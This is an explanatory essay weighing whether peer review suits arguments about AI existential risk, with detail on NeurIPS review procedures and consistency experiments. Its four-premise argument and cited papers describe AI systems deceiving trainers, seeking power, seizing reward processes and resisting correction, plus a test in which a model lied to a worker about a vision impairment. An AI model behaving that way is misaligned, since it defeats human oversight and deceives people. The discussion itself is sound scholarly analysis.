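# Whether peer review is the right test for arguments about AI existential risk

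## What peer review is and what an argument for AI existential risk contains

In peer review, a journal or conference asks experts to assess a manuscript and uses their assessments to decide whether to publish it. Most academic fields publish this way, and many people outside them treat peer review as the mark of serious work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk reached the public by other routes, such as books, blog posts and institute reports. Critics hold this against the arguments. Defenders answer that peer review, at least as machine learning researchers practise it, is poorly suited to arguments about future systems. Who is right depends on how referees assess manuscripts and on what kinds of claims the arguments contain.

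### Review at a journal

An author sends a manuscript to a journal's editor, who may turn it down at once, in what academics call a desk rejection. This usually means that the paper is outside the journal's subject or plainly weak, but Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that returned his paper without review because it had too few referees for the number of submissions.

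If the editor keeps the manuscript, he or she then looks for specialists willing to read it. The philosophers of science Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, put the usual number at one to three. These referees are usually unpaid and anonymous, and under double-blind review they are not told the author's name either. Each writes a report on the paper's merits and faults, normally with a recommendation to accept, reject or ask for changes. The editor weighs the reports and makes the decision, but is not bound by the recommendations.

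Journals accept few papers without changes. More often the editor asks the author to revise the paper and answer the criticisms point by point. The editor may then send the new version back to the same referees. This can happen more than once, so a journal's review has no fixed end date and often takes many months. An author whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal, so a rejection reflects the judgement of one editor and a few readers rather than a whole field.

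### Review at a machine learning conference

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, publish mainly through large annual conferences. Two of the biggest are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML 2026 involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. At that size, nobody can hold a separate, open-ended discussion of each paper, and all papers go through review on the same timetable.

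NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set May 6 as the deadline for full papers and September 24 as the day when authors would hear the result. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the review process between those dates. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices. Referees bid for the papers they want to read and are then assigned papers. According to the NeurIPS (2026) timeline, they had from May 29 to June 25 to write their reviews. Each referee describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses and scores it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The referee also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5.

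Authors saw their reviews on July 22 and had five days to reply, in no more than 10,000 characters per review. They could not submit a revised paper. Authors, referees and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the referees and area chair continued for another week without the authors. The area chair is a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, writes a summary judgement on each (the meta-review) and decides with a senior colleague whether to accept it. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), area chairs' reading of the reviews "largely determines our program". For 2026 the organisers asked area chairs to write a first meta-review before the authors replied, so that authors would know which criticisms mattered.

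The biggest difference between a conference and a journal is that a conference has no second round of review. It can accept a paper and expect its authors to improve it, but it cannot give them six months to revise and then review the paper again. An author who needs that long has to submit again, usually to the next conference and with different referees. Conference submissions usually report a new method, experiment or theorem, but in 2025 NeurIPS opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view. It received 496 viable submissions (NeurIPS, 2025).

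### What referees do not do

Referees at NeurIPS work mostly from the text of a paper rather than by repeating its experiments. The conference encourages authors to submit code but does not generally require it, and its security advice is addressed to referees who are "planning to run" the code, so running it is optional. Referees also need not read the supplementary material, where authors tend to put full proofs and experimental details. A referee who gives a confidence score of 3 out of 5 is "fairly confident" in the verdict but states that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

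Referees may leave some of the reading to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some referees either to a ban on these models or to a rule that allowed limited help. The rule had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted. In a later survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the referees under the ban said they had used a language model anyway.

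*In referees we trust?* (Baldwin 2017) quotes Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the publisher Public Library of Science, as saying that passing peer review means between one and four people read the paper "and didn't see any major problems". Eisen was correcting people who take review as proof that a result is right, and his remark seems a fair description of the procedure. Researchers have measured how reliably such reading separates good papers from bad. Referees don't rerun experiments, so they have to trust that an experiment was done as reported. This matters less for an argument made of definitions and inferences, because every step is on the page and a referee with enough time and the right training could check it.

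### Preprints

A preprint is a paper made public before peer review or without it, usually on a server such as arXiv, which began in 1991 as a service for physicists. Machine learning researchers tend to read preprints first, largely because of the conference calendar. A team that submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 waited twenty weeks for an answer, and if rejected would have had to resubmit and wait through another review cycle. Preprints also help researchers get credit for their work. As Heesen and Bright point out, scientists give credit to whoever publishes a finding first, and a preprint puts a public date on the claim.

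Conferences have adapted to preprints. NeurIPS accepts papers that are already online under their authors' names, though referees may not search for them. Referees are to treat earlier preprints and published papers alike when judging whether a submission is new. In parts of mathematics and physics, Heesen and Bright write, posting a paper to arXiv counts as publishing it for most purposes, and journal review is almost an afterthought.

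A preprint carries no referee's verdict, and its presence on a server does not show whether any competent person outside the team that wrote it has checked it. But much of what machine learning researchers read and build on every week has not been peer reviewed either.

### How refereeing became the norm

The expectation that serious science passes through outside referees dates from the twentieth century, mostly from its second half. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces systematic written reports to a proposal that the English polymath William Whewell made to the Royal Society of London in 1831. For the next hundred years, refereeing was optional for journals. *Nature* relied on its own editors well into the twentieth century without harm to its reputation. When the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein an anonymous report in 1936, Einstein protested that he had not authorised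 anyone to show his paper to specialists, and he took it elsewhere. According to Baldwin, that journal made refereeing of every paper its official policy only in the 1960s. Refereeing spread after the Second World War partly because editors had more submissions than they could handle. Baldwin attributes its link with scientific legitimacy to American politics. Public spending on research had soared, legislators wanted a say in where it went, and at congressional hearings in 1975 scientists defended review by colleagues as indispensable to science. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, date the phrase "peer review" to the early 1970s, while Baldwin finds it in the scientific press of the 1960s, at first for committees that judged grants. This history shows that science has managed without peer review before, though a recent norm may still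 be a good one.

### The risk case in four premises

The arguments that advanced AI poses an existential risk can together be called the risk case. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists ten of them, and some have little in common beyond their conclusion. The argument below adapts the first on that list, "competent non-aligned agents", and states a step that the original leaves implicit.

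1. Developers will build AI systems that are more capable than people and that pursue long-term goals. (Forecast)
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. (Empirical claim)
3. Such systems would have reason to gain power and to resist correction. (Conceptual claim)
4. They could succeed. (Forecast)

So humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

The labels matter because each kind of claim needs a different kind of check. A forecast concerns systems or events that do not yet exist, so nobody can check it directly. Observation or experiment can support or undermine an empirical claim now. A conceptual claim rests mainly on definitions, analogy and inference, so a critic tests it by looking for an ambiguous term, a counterexample or a step that does not follow.

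Premise 1 is a forecast of how capable AI agents will become. Agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, already exist, and NeurIPS has rules for authors who use them in research. It is still uncertain whether developers will make agents that outperform people in all areas and plan years ahead.

Premise 2, the claim about training, is the one that laboratories can study today, by training a system towards a goal and observing what it does in situations its developers did not foresee. AI Impacts states the corresponding step more strongly, predicting that humans will not work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. Premise 2 is easier to test, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because a fault in present training methods poses no existential risk if developers fix it before the powerful systems arrive. A reader who commented on the list also objected that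 current models learn a sophisticated understanding of human motives from human writing, which makes wildly mistaken goals less likely. The usual answer is that a system can understand what people want without adopting it as its own goal.

The original argument goes straight from competence to power and includes no reason for a system to seek power. Premise 3 supplies one with an idea that writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. A system that aims to maximise the output of a group of factories over twenty years will do better with more money and computing power. It will do worse, by the standard of its present goal, if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. The same three conclusions follow for almost any other long-term goal, with no need for malice or a survival instinct. They depend on the goal being long-term, because a system whose only goal is to finish a translation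 by noon gains next to nothing from a larger bank account. A critic can therefore accept the reasoning and still deny that real systems will be agents with long-term goals.

Defenders of premise 4, the forecast that such systems could succeed, often use an analogy that AI Impacts lists as an argument in its own right: humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities to think and coordinate, so something with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. AI Impacts also lists objections to the analogy. Human dominance may owe more to accumulated culture than to individual brains, and elephants are far cleverer than beetles but don't rule over them. AI Impacts adds that the main argument seems to apply equally to corporations, which have not taken over. One commenter replied that some corporations might well endanger humanity if nobody kept them in check. That seems right, and the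 question then is whether the checks that restrain companies would also restrain AI systems.

The conclusion is stated only as a "could", and how much it should worry anyone depends on how likely it is that all the premises are true. If each has an 80% probability, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Two readers who differ moderately on every premise can therefore reach very different estimates. Rejecting one premise does not refute the whole case for AI risk, because other arguments on the list, such as the one that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, do not depend on AI systems having goals of their own.

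### Three jobs for one procedure

Someone who asks whether an argument like this has passed peer review may be asking for any of three things. One is a filter. Heesen and Bright report that people usually describe the purpose of review as quality control. Review can fail at this by letting unsound work through (false acceptance) or by turning sound work away (false rejection).

Referees also help to settle which questions and methods belong to a field. Baldwin dates this role to the late nineteenth century, when complaints about bad papers turned the referee from an editor's adviser into a gatekeeper responsible for the scientific literature as a whole. The power to refuse publication can also protect a field's current assumptions or members, and people often use the word "gatekeeping" to complain about this.

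The third job is to confer legitimacy, which means telling people who cannot judge a paper themselves that they may rely on it. Journalists who ask "Has this been peer reviewed?" want this assurance, and so do officials. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) says that the main value of review is trust among scientists, and that this trust can extend to policy decisions. That is a large extension, because a referee who finds a paper clear, original and free of obvious error has not judged whether a government should act on it.

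## The objection that the risk case has not been peer reviewed

Critics who fault the risk case for lacking peer review seldom say which of these jobs they wanted referees to do. Their wording also varies, and several who seem to be making this objection are actually making a different one.

### Who makes the objection

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, raised the objection in Scientific American in August 2023. Their article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, responds to a statement in which the non-profit Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The article calls such talk a distraction from the harm AI already does, for instance through wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing.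 It urges the public and regulators to look instead to "scholars and activists who practice peer review" and who have pushed back against AI hype.

Hanna and Bender are harsher about the other side's research. They write that too many AI publications come from company laboratories or from academic groups with heavy industry funding, and that many rest on "junk science", such as results that nobody can reproduce and tests that do not measure what they are supposed to. One of their examples is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page preprint in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find intelligence in the output of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Another is OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4, in which the company stated that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. Hanna and Bender answer that nobody can test this while OpenAI keeps the data secret.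 They say that "AI doomers" then cite such work to fix the world's attention on a fantasy of machines going rogue.

Both examples report what one model could do. They bear on the forecast that developers will build systems more capable than people (premise 1 of the argument above), but hardly on the claim that a system with long-term goals would have reason to resist correction (premise 3). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended that claim in a 2014 book, nine years before GPT-4 appeared. A reader who rejected "Sparks" would still have to answer most of the argument.

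Bender and Hanna's *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), a June episode of the podcast they host together, goes through one preprint from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at length. The DeepMind researchers had tested Gemini 1.0 models for potentially dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people and breaking into computers. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged what they called early warning signs. Hanna was away, and Bender's guest was Ali Alkhatib, a computer scientist who formerly directed the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco.

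The programme notes accuse the company of using a preprint server "as a means to dodge peer review", and Alkhatib calls the paper an "end run around peer review". He thinks the paper probably would not have passed, and he is more annoyed because within weeks people were citing it in the journal *Science* and in legislative proposals in Europe and the United States. He concedes that peer review has plenty of problems. Bender made the same complaint about OpenAI in a social media thread on a test in which a model told a worker that it had a vision impairment. She put "research" in scare quotes because the company "isn't bothering with peer review".

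Some critics dismiss AI risk for reasons other than a lack of peer review. In the row of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, backed him up and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Critics replied quickly, on other grounds.

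The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, because people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. He thinks the real counter-argument is about the framing, which the AI industry has been free to choose. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the two companies believe. But he doubts that they have much expertise outside their technical work, and says he has never seen anyone in their camp give a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill everybody. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, asks what kind of evidence supports a date. He wants editors to tell readers in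 the opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim rests on a laboratory result, an expert forecast or a hypothetical scenario.

These are objections to expertise, reasoning and evidence. Coxon's defenders could try to answer all of them without submitting anything to a journal, and a referee's approval alone would not answer any. Davila Montenegro cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in a refereed journal, in which many gave meaningful probabilities to outcomes as bad as human extinction. He points out that refereeing the survey does not turn their opinions into a measured rate. Bender, too, sometimes appeals only to evidence. When the BBC asked her in May 2026 about AI companies that warn about their own products, she spoke of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

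### Four claims in one objection

In an hour, the podcast covers nearly everything people mean by the objection. Bender and Alkhatib suggest that the paper is probably bad, since it has not been peer reviewed, and that its authors were avoiding scrutiny. They resent its influence on scientists and legislators, which they think it has not earned. They also say that parts of it are not science.

A critic can hold any of these objections without the others. Researchers might avoid hostile referees and still write an excellent paper, and a government might give far too much weight to a sound argument. Refuting the charge of poor quality therefore does not answer the charge of undue influence. In much of the dispute over peer review, people rebut a claim that was not their opponents' main concern.

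### What missing review shows about quality

Readers have reason to suspect that an unreviewed paper is poor if nearly all competent authors in its field send their work to referees. That reason is weaker in fields where more competent authors publish without review.

Suppose a field where careers depend on journals produces 1,000 papers, half of them sound, and that 90% of the sound papers and 40% of the unsound ones are eventually published after peer review. That leaves 50 sound and 300 unsound papers that haven't been. A paper from this group has a 50 in 350 chance of being sound, or about 14%, compared with 50% for a paper drawn from all 1,000.

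Suppose a field where people mostly read preprints has 500 sound papers and 500 unsound ones, and that 40% of the sound papers and 25% of the unsound ones are published after review. That leaves 300 sound and 375 unsound papers unreviewed. The chance that an unreviewed paper is sound is therefore 300 in 675, or about 44%, which is only slightly below the 50% for all papers in the field.

The percentages are invented, but the rule behind them is general:

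odds of soundness, given no review = starting odds × (share of sound papers without review ÷ share of unsound papers without review)

In the journal field the ratio is 10% to 60%, so a lack of review lowers even odds that a paper is sound to 1 to 6. In the preprint field the ratio is 60% to 75%, which lowers them only to 4 to 5. A sceptic who initially gives papers on AI risk a 20% chance of being sound (odds of 1 to 4) would lower that to 4% using the journal field's ratio, or to about 17% using the preprint field's. Passing review has a similar effect in both fields, raising a 50% chance of being sound to 69% in the journal field and 62% in the preprint field, so the fields differ mainly in what a reader can conclude when review is missing.

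Experimental work on AI safety seems closer to a field where preprints are the norm. Most of it comes from machine learning researchers, who routinely read and cite preprints, and from company laboratories that publish their own reports. Alkhatib unintentionally supports this when he remarks that the DeepMind authors all know how to submit papers to conferences. If people who could get through review often don't bother, the lack of it is weak evidence about their competence. Bender adds that researchers habitually cite the preprint version even of papers that NeurIPS has accepted, so an outsider who goes by the citation will count some reviewed work as unreviewed, which weakens the inference further.

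It is harder to judge what a lack of peer review shows about conceptual work. A philosopher at a university has good reason to publish in journals, so if one argues for AI risk only on a blog, it is fair to wonder why. But many of the best-known authors work outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made their case in a popular 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People outside universities gain little from journal articles, so not writing them mostly reflects how they earn their living. A critic may answer that authors who never face a referee are also under less pressure to read the existing literature and deal with obvious counterexamples. That is plausible, but it is a reason to lower the starting odds, and the critic needs examples of bad work to support it, because the calculation already includes the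 absence of review.

The sum also treats all unreviewed work alike, although some authors submitted their papers and were rejected while others never submitted them. Rejection by several journals would be much stronger evidence against a paper than never having been submitted. The sum applies only to a reader who knows only whether the paper passed review. Anyone who has read it and checked the four premises for ambiguous terms has better evidence, whether or not they found any.

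### Avoiding scrutiny, gaining influence and being science

Alkhatib accuses DeepMind of dodging peer review. He argues that serious authors would have cut the DeepMind paper into four or five shorter ones and sent them to anonymous reviewers, who would not have known that Google DeepMind stood behind them. He infers that the authors did not think very highly of their own work. A more ordinary explanation is that the paper was meant to set out a whole programme of tests in one place, which made it too long for a conference's page limit.

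Posting a paper in public still exposes it to criticism. Bender and Alkhatib spent most of an episode on this one, and some of their criticisms were ones a good referee might have made. The authors cite a paper on extremist recruitment when discussing the persuasive powers of AI. Bender knew that paper, and she says it concerns a different danger, that people might use a language model to fill message boards. She also noticed that DeepMind had tested versions of its models that the public cannot use, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Without peer review, however, the authors did not have to answer criticisms, and no referee could refuse publication.

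That obligation can also protect authors. Alkhatib's main statistical complaint concerns an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot and then decided how much of a bonus to give to charity. He says the researchers cannot claim with statistical confidence that the chatbot made any difference, because the 95% confidence intervals for the average donations overlap. But two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose the averages are 0 and 3, each with a standard error of 1. The intervals run from about −2 to 2 and from about 1 to 5. The standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.4, and a difference of 3 is 2.1 times that, enough to pass the usual 5% threshold. DeepMind's claim may still have been too strong, since by Alkhatib's account the intervals in its chart overlap heavily. If a referee had made his argument, the authors could have corrected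 it before the editor made a decision.

The accusation is stronger against authors who withhold what a critic would need. Hanna and Bender make this kind of point about GPT-4. If OpenAI will not describe its training data, outsiders cannot check whether a problem was new to the model. A journal could require disclosure before publishing, but many do not, so the remedy is openness, which peer review sometimes enforces.

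The influence is real. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of AI models, but the governor vetoed it. This influence came through an open letter, a short public statement and the signatures of famous scientists, and very little of it came through research papers. Stricter refereeing of "Sparks" would not have changed that. It is fair to ask whether these people deserved to be heard, but that question is about who should have a say in policy, and it would remain even if every paper on the subject had passed peer review.

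On whether the work is science, Bender criticizes a section in which eight professional forecasters, hired by DeepMind, predict how future models will do on its tests. She objects that the forecasters are guessing about things they cannot know, and says "that's not science". She accepts that researchers may survey people's expectations when those expectations are the subject of the study. This distinction is sensible, but it does not depend on peer review, because refereeing does not change whether a study is a forecast or an experiment. Her complaint also raises the question of whether science can include claims that nobody can yet falsify, which peer review cannot settle.

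### The reviewed part of the risk case

The objection assumes that the risk case has not been peer reviewed, which is partly true. Blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, as Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy noted in a 2015 survey published in a physics journal. But a fair number of papers defending some or all of the argument have passed peer review.

Several papers that argue for the risk have appeared in philosophy journals or journals close to philosophy. In *Synthese* in 2023, Leonard Dung examined existing cases of misaligned AI and what they imply for future systems. A year later, in *AI & Society*, he argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, a stronger claim than many blog posts on AI risk make. Bostrom argued in *Global Policy* in 2013 that preventing existential risk should be a global priority.

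Others appeared in AI research venues. In *AI Magazine* in 2022, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably try to take control of the process that delivers them. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, Richard Ngo and colleagues argued that current training methods could produce systems that deceive their trainers and seek power in pursuit of unintended goals. Together, the two papers cover premises 2 and 3, the claims about training and about power.

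The claim that the risk case has not been peer reviewed is false if it means that no serious version has passed peer review, but it is true of many versions the public has heard of. A critic could still object that the popular versions go further than the reviewed ones, but would have to show where, which Dung's paper makes harder than one might expect.

### Eighty-one papers and a disappointed review

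The most direct evidence of what peer review has done for this literature comes from a paper in *AI and Ethics* by Bareis and colleagues, who study the social effects of technology. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work in English that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, 159 in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers, then dropped another 29 after a closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

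They deliberately chose reviewed work, on the working assumption that these databases' standards for inclusion guarantee rigorous scrutiny, "also concerning their quality of argumentation". If that was right, the 81 papers would contain the most careful version of the case for AI risk.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the literature is full of bold and often unsubstantiated claims, made in places with an almost messianic confidence. Many authors define AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable proportion connect loss of control with consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire either. One paper they quote defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one, and another predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Numerical forecasts are very common. Alexey Turchin, for example, gave a 5% chance that artificial general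 intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, would arrive within a few years of 2019. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look precise. Their main complaint is that almost nobody discusses the chips, money and politics on which any development of AI depends.

Critics who say that referees have never looked at the risk case must account for 81 reviewed papers, although not all of them support it. Defenders who cite the reviewed literature must account for three academics who read it closely and found much of it poor. If Bareis and colleagues are right, referees accepted a good deal of weak work. If they are wrong, competent academics disagree sharply about what a good argument in this area looks like, and whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on which of them the editor asks to review it. Either way, an outsider can infer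 less about these arguments from the fact that they passed review than the authors had assumed.

The study cannot show that review makes no difference, because Bareis and colleagues did not apply their coding sheet to a comparable set of blog posts and preprints, which might have come out much worse. They write "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" where a count would have helped, so a reader cannot tell whether the belief in machine sentience appears in ten of the papers or fifty. The databases are also a crude guide to quality, since they admit whole journals and proceedings, whose standards vary. The search ended in September 2024, so it misses everything written about the much more capable models of the two years since. The study also cites neither Cohen's paper nor Ngo's, which are among the likelier places to find a careful version of the argument.

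### Whether the papers deserved the verdict

Some of the faults that Bareis and colleagues list are faults only from a particular point of view. They object to a functionalist theory of mind, which holds that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. They are right that philosophers have disputed this for decades, but it is one of the main positions, and a referee who rejected papers for holding it would be taking sides. The four-premise argument does not depend on it anyway. A system that pursues a goal competently could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything, and Davila Montenegro, a critic of extinction forecasts, agrees that one can assess risk from behaviour and consequences without settling whether a system has experiences. Bareis and colleagues even count as part of the trend a passage in which Dung defines dangerous systems by ability and leaves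 open what minds are. He says only that such systems would presumably have to surpass people in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

Their complaint about numbers is partly right. A bare "5%" looks more scientific than it is, and Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked. But Bareis and colleagues prefer to judge how plausible a future is, and such judgements can be too vague. Two people can agree that something is "implausible" when one means a one in ten chance and the other means one in a million, and that difference is most of what matters when the outcome is the end of humanity. When an estimate's assumptions are written out, a critic can at least say which of them is wrong.

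The point about chips, money and politics is the strongest of the three, if it is applied to the right premises. Someone who forecasts superhuman AI by a certain year should explain where the electricity and processors will come from, but no such explanation is needed to argue that most long-term goals give a system reason to seek power.

The paper, which is about the rigour of peer-reviewed papers, contains mistakes that its own referees missed. It states that the review was limited to articles in the two databases, yet it also analyses a blog post by Yudkowsky and a debate between him and the economist Robin Hanson, both of which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published itself. It refers to AlphaGo, the program behind the famous breakthrough in the board game Go, as "Aleph Alpha", which is a German AI company. Some of the reference numbers lead to the wrong work. None of this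 refutes the main finding, and every long paper contains slips, but lay readers suppose that peer review catches mistakes like these.

### The sceptics' side of the literature

The objection that supporters of the risk case publish too much outside journals also applies to its opponents. Bareis and colleagues remark that critical voices seem to publish outside the databases they searched. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write that newspapers and magazines had given sceptics plenty of room, but hardly any scholarly work had set out the sceptical position rigorously. They name one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

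That undercounts the sceptics a little. The 81 papers include David Thorstad's argument in *Philosophical Studies* against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace until it far surpasses us. They also include one by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who think that futurists can contradict themselves freely because so few people understand the technology, and one by B. V. E. Hyde, who calls it "utter folly" to feel obliged to people living a million years from now. Sceptics can therefore find some refereed support, but it mostly does not contain the arguments they use in public.

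Swoboda and colleagues picked out three of those and rewrote them as premises and conclusions. The one closest to Hanna and Bender's essay is the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. Its second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from that harm.

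The argument is valid, so its critics have to dispute its premises. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then made people worry. They add that more investment need not distract from present harms, because some of it could go towards addressing them. They also reply that executives were not the only people to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, since academics, politicians and campaigners signed it too. A sceptic could answer that a long list of signatures does not show who has access to ministers. But the dispute is now about particular factual claims, unlike most of the exchanges in the press.

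Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His affiliation is a reason to read the paper's treatment of its opponents with care. Readers can do so because the paper sets out the premises one by one.

Hanna and Bender's essay is harder to check in this way because it is an opinion article, and Scientific American labels it as one. If a lack of peer review counted heavily against an argument, it would count against theirs. They could fairly reply that the harms they describe are documented and that readers can look up the research. A defender of the risk case can make the same reply about premise 2, on which there are experiments, but not about a forecast of what machines will be able to do in ten years.

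## How well peer review separates good work from bad

When Bareis and colleagues restricted their search to refereed papers, they trusted referees to separate good work from bad. Researchers have tested this ability by having the same papers reviewed more than once and comparing the judgments, and by having referees review papers whose quality was already known. The first test is easier because nobody has to know which papers are really good.

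### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees finished reviewing 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. This figure is rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would survive a second review between 38% and a little over 60%.

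To find out where the disagreement came from, they treated each referee's score as a sum:

score = quality that all referees see + this referee's general leniency + this referee's own opinion of the paper

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a combination of a part shared by all of a paper's referees, the referee's leniency and the referee's personal opinion. They fitted the model to around 6,000 scores and found a variance of 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from personal opinion. The model treats the shared part as quality, but it would also include any bias the referees share, such as being impressed by dense mathematics or put off by novelty. Cortes and Lawrence imagine a conference that accepts papers according to how many references they contain, where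 committees would agree with each other but choose badly.

Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had since cited the papers submitted in 2014. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between referees' scores and later citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for those the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but real. One rejected paper had collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 referees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

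The correlation among accepted papers may understate how well referees judge quality. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the scores in a sample are similar. Height, for example, is a weak guide to who scores most in a professional basketball league, though it matters a lot for getting into the league.

### From 23% to a half

NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, and many researchers suspected that its reviewing had got worse. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who chaired the 2021 programme, repeated the 2014 experiment with 882 papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

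| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers. If both had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

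The figure of a half follows from the same table. Every split verdict consists of one acceptance and one rejection, so the 203 splits account for 203 acceptances. The first committee accepted 206 papers and the second 195, which makes 401 acceptances altogether, and 203 is 50.6% of 401. In general:

share of acceptances that another committee would reverse = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)

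When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on 23.0% of them and accepted 22.7% on average, so about 51% of acceptances were not repeated by the other committee. The 203 rejections in the split verdicts were only 14.9% of all rejections and withdrawals, because there were far more of those than acceptances. Rejections were therefore more repeatable than acceptances, but mostly because the acceptance rate was low. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would have repeated 77% of its rejections.

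The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Random selections of those sizes would share about one paper (29 × 25 ÷ 882). Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

### What the committees disagreed about

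Many of the 203 splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if those cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate drops to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and their senior colleagues the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the different decisions. Respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real dispute in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%.

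Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as a wrong proof, that the other had missed, but this seems to have been uncommon. The chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for that reason. Most of the disagreement appears to have been about how much a paper contributed. In a parallel survey, even co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time over which was better.

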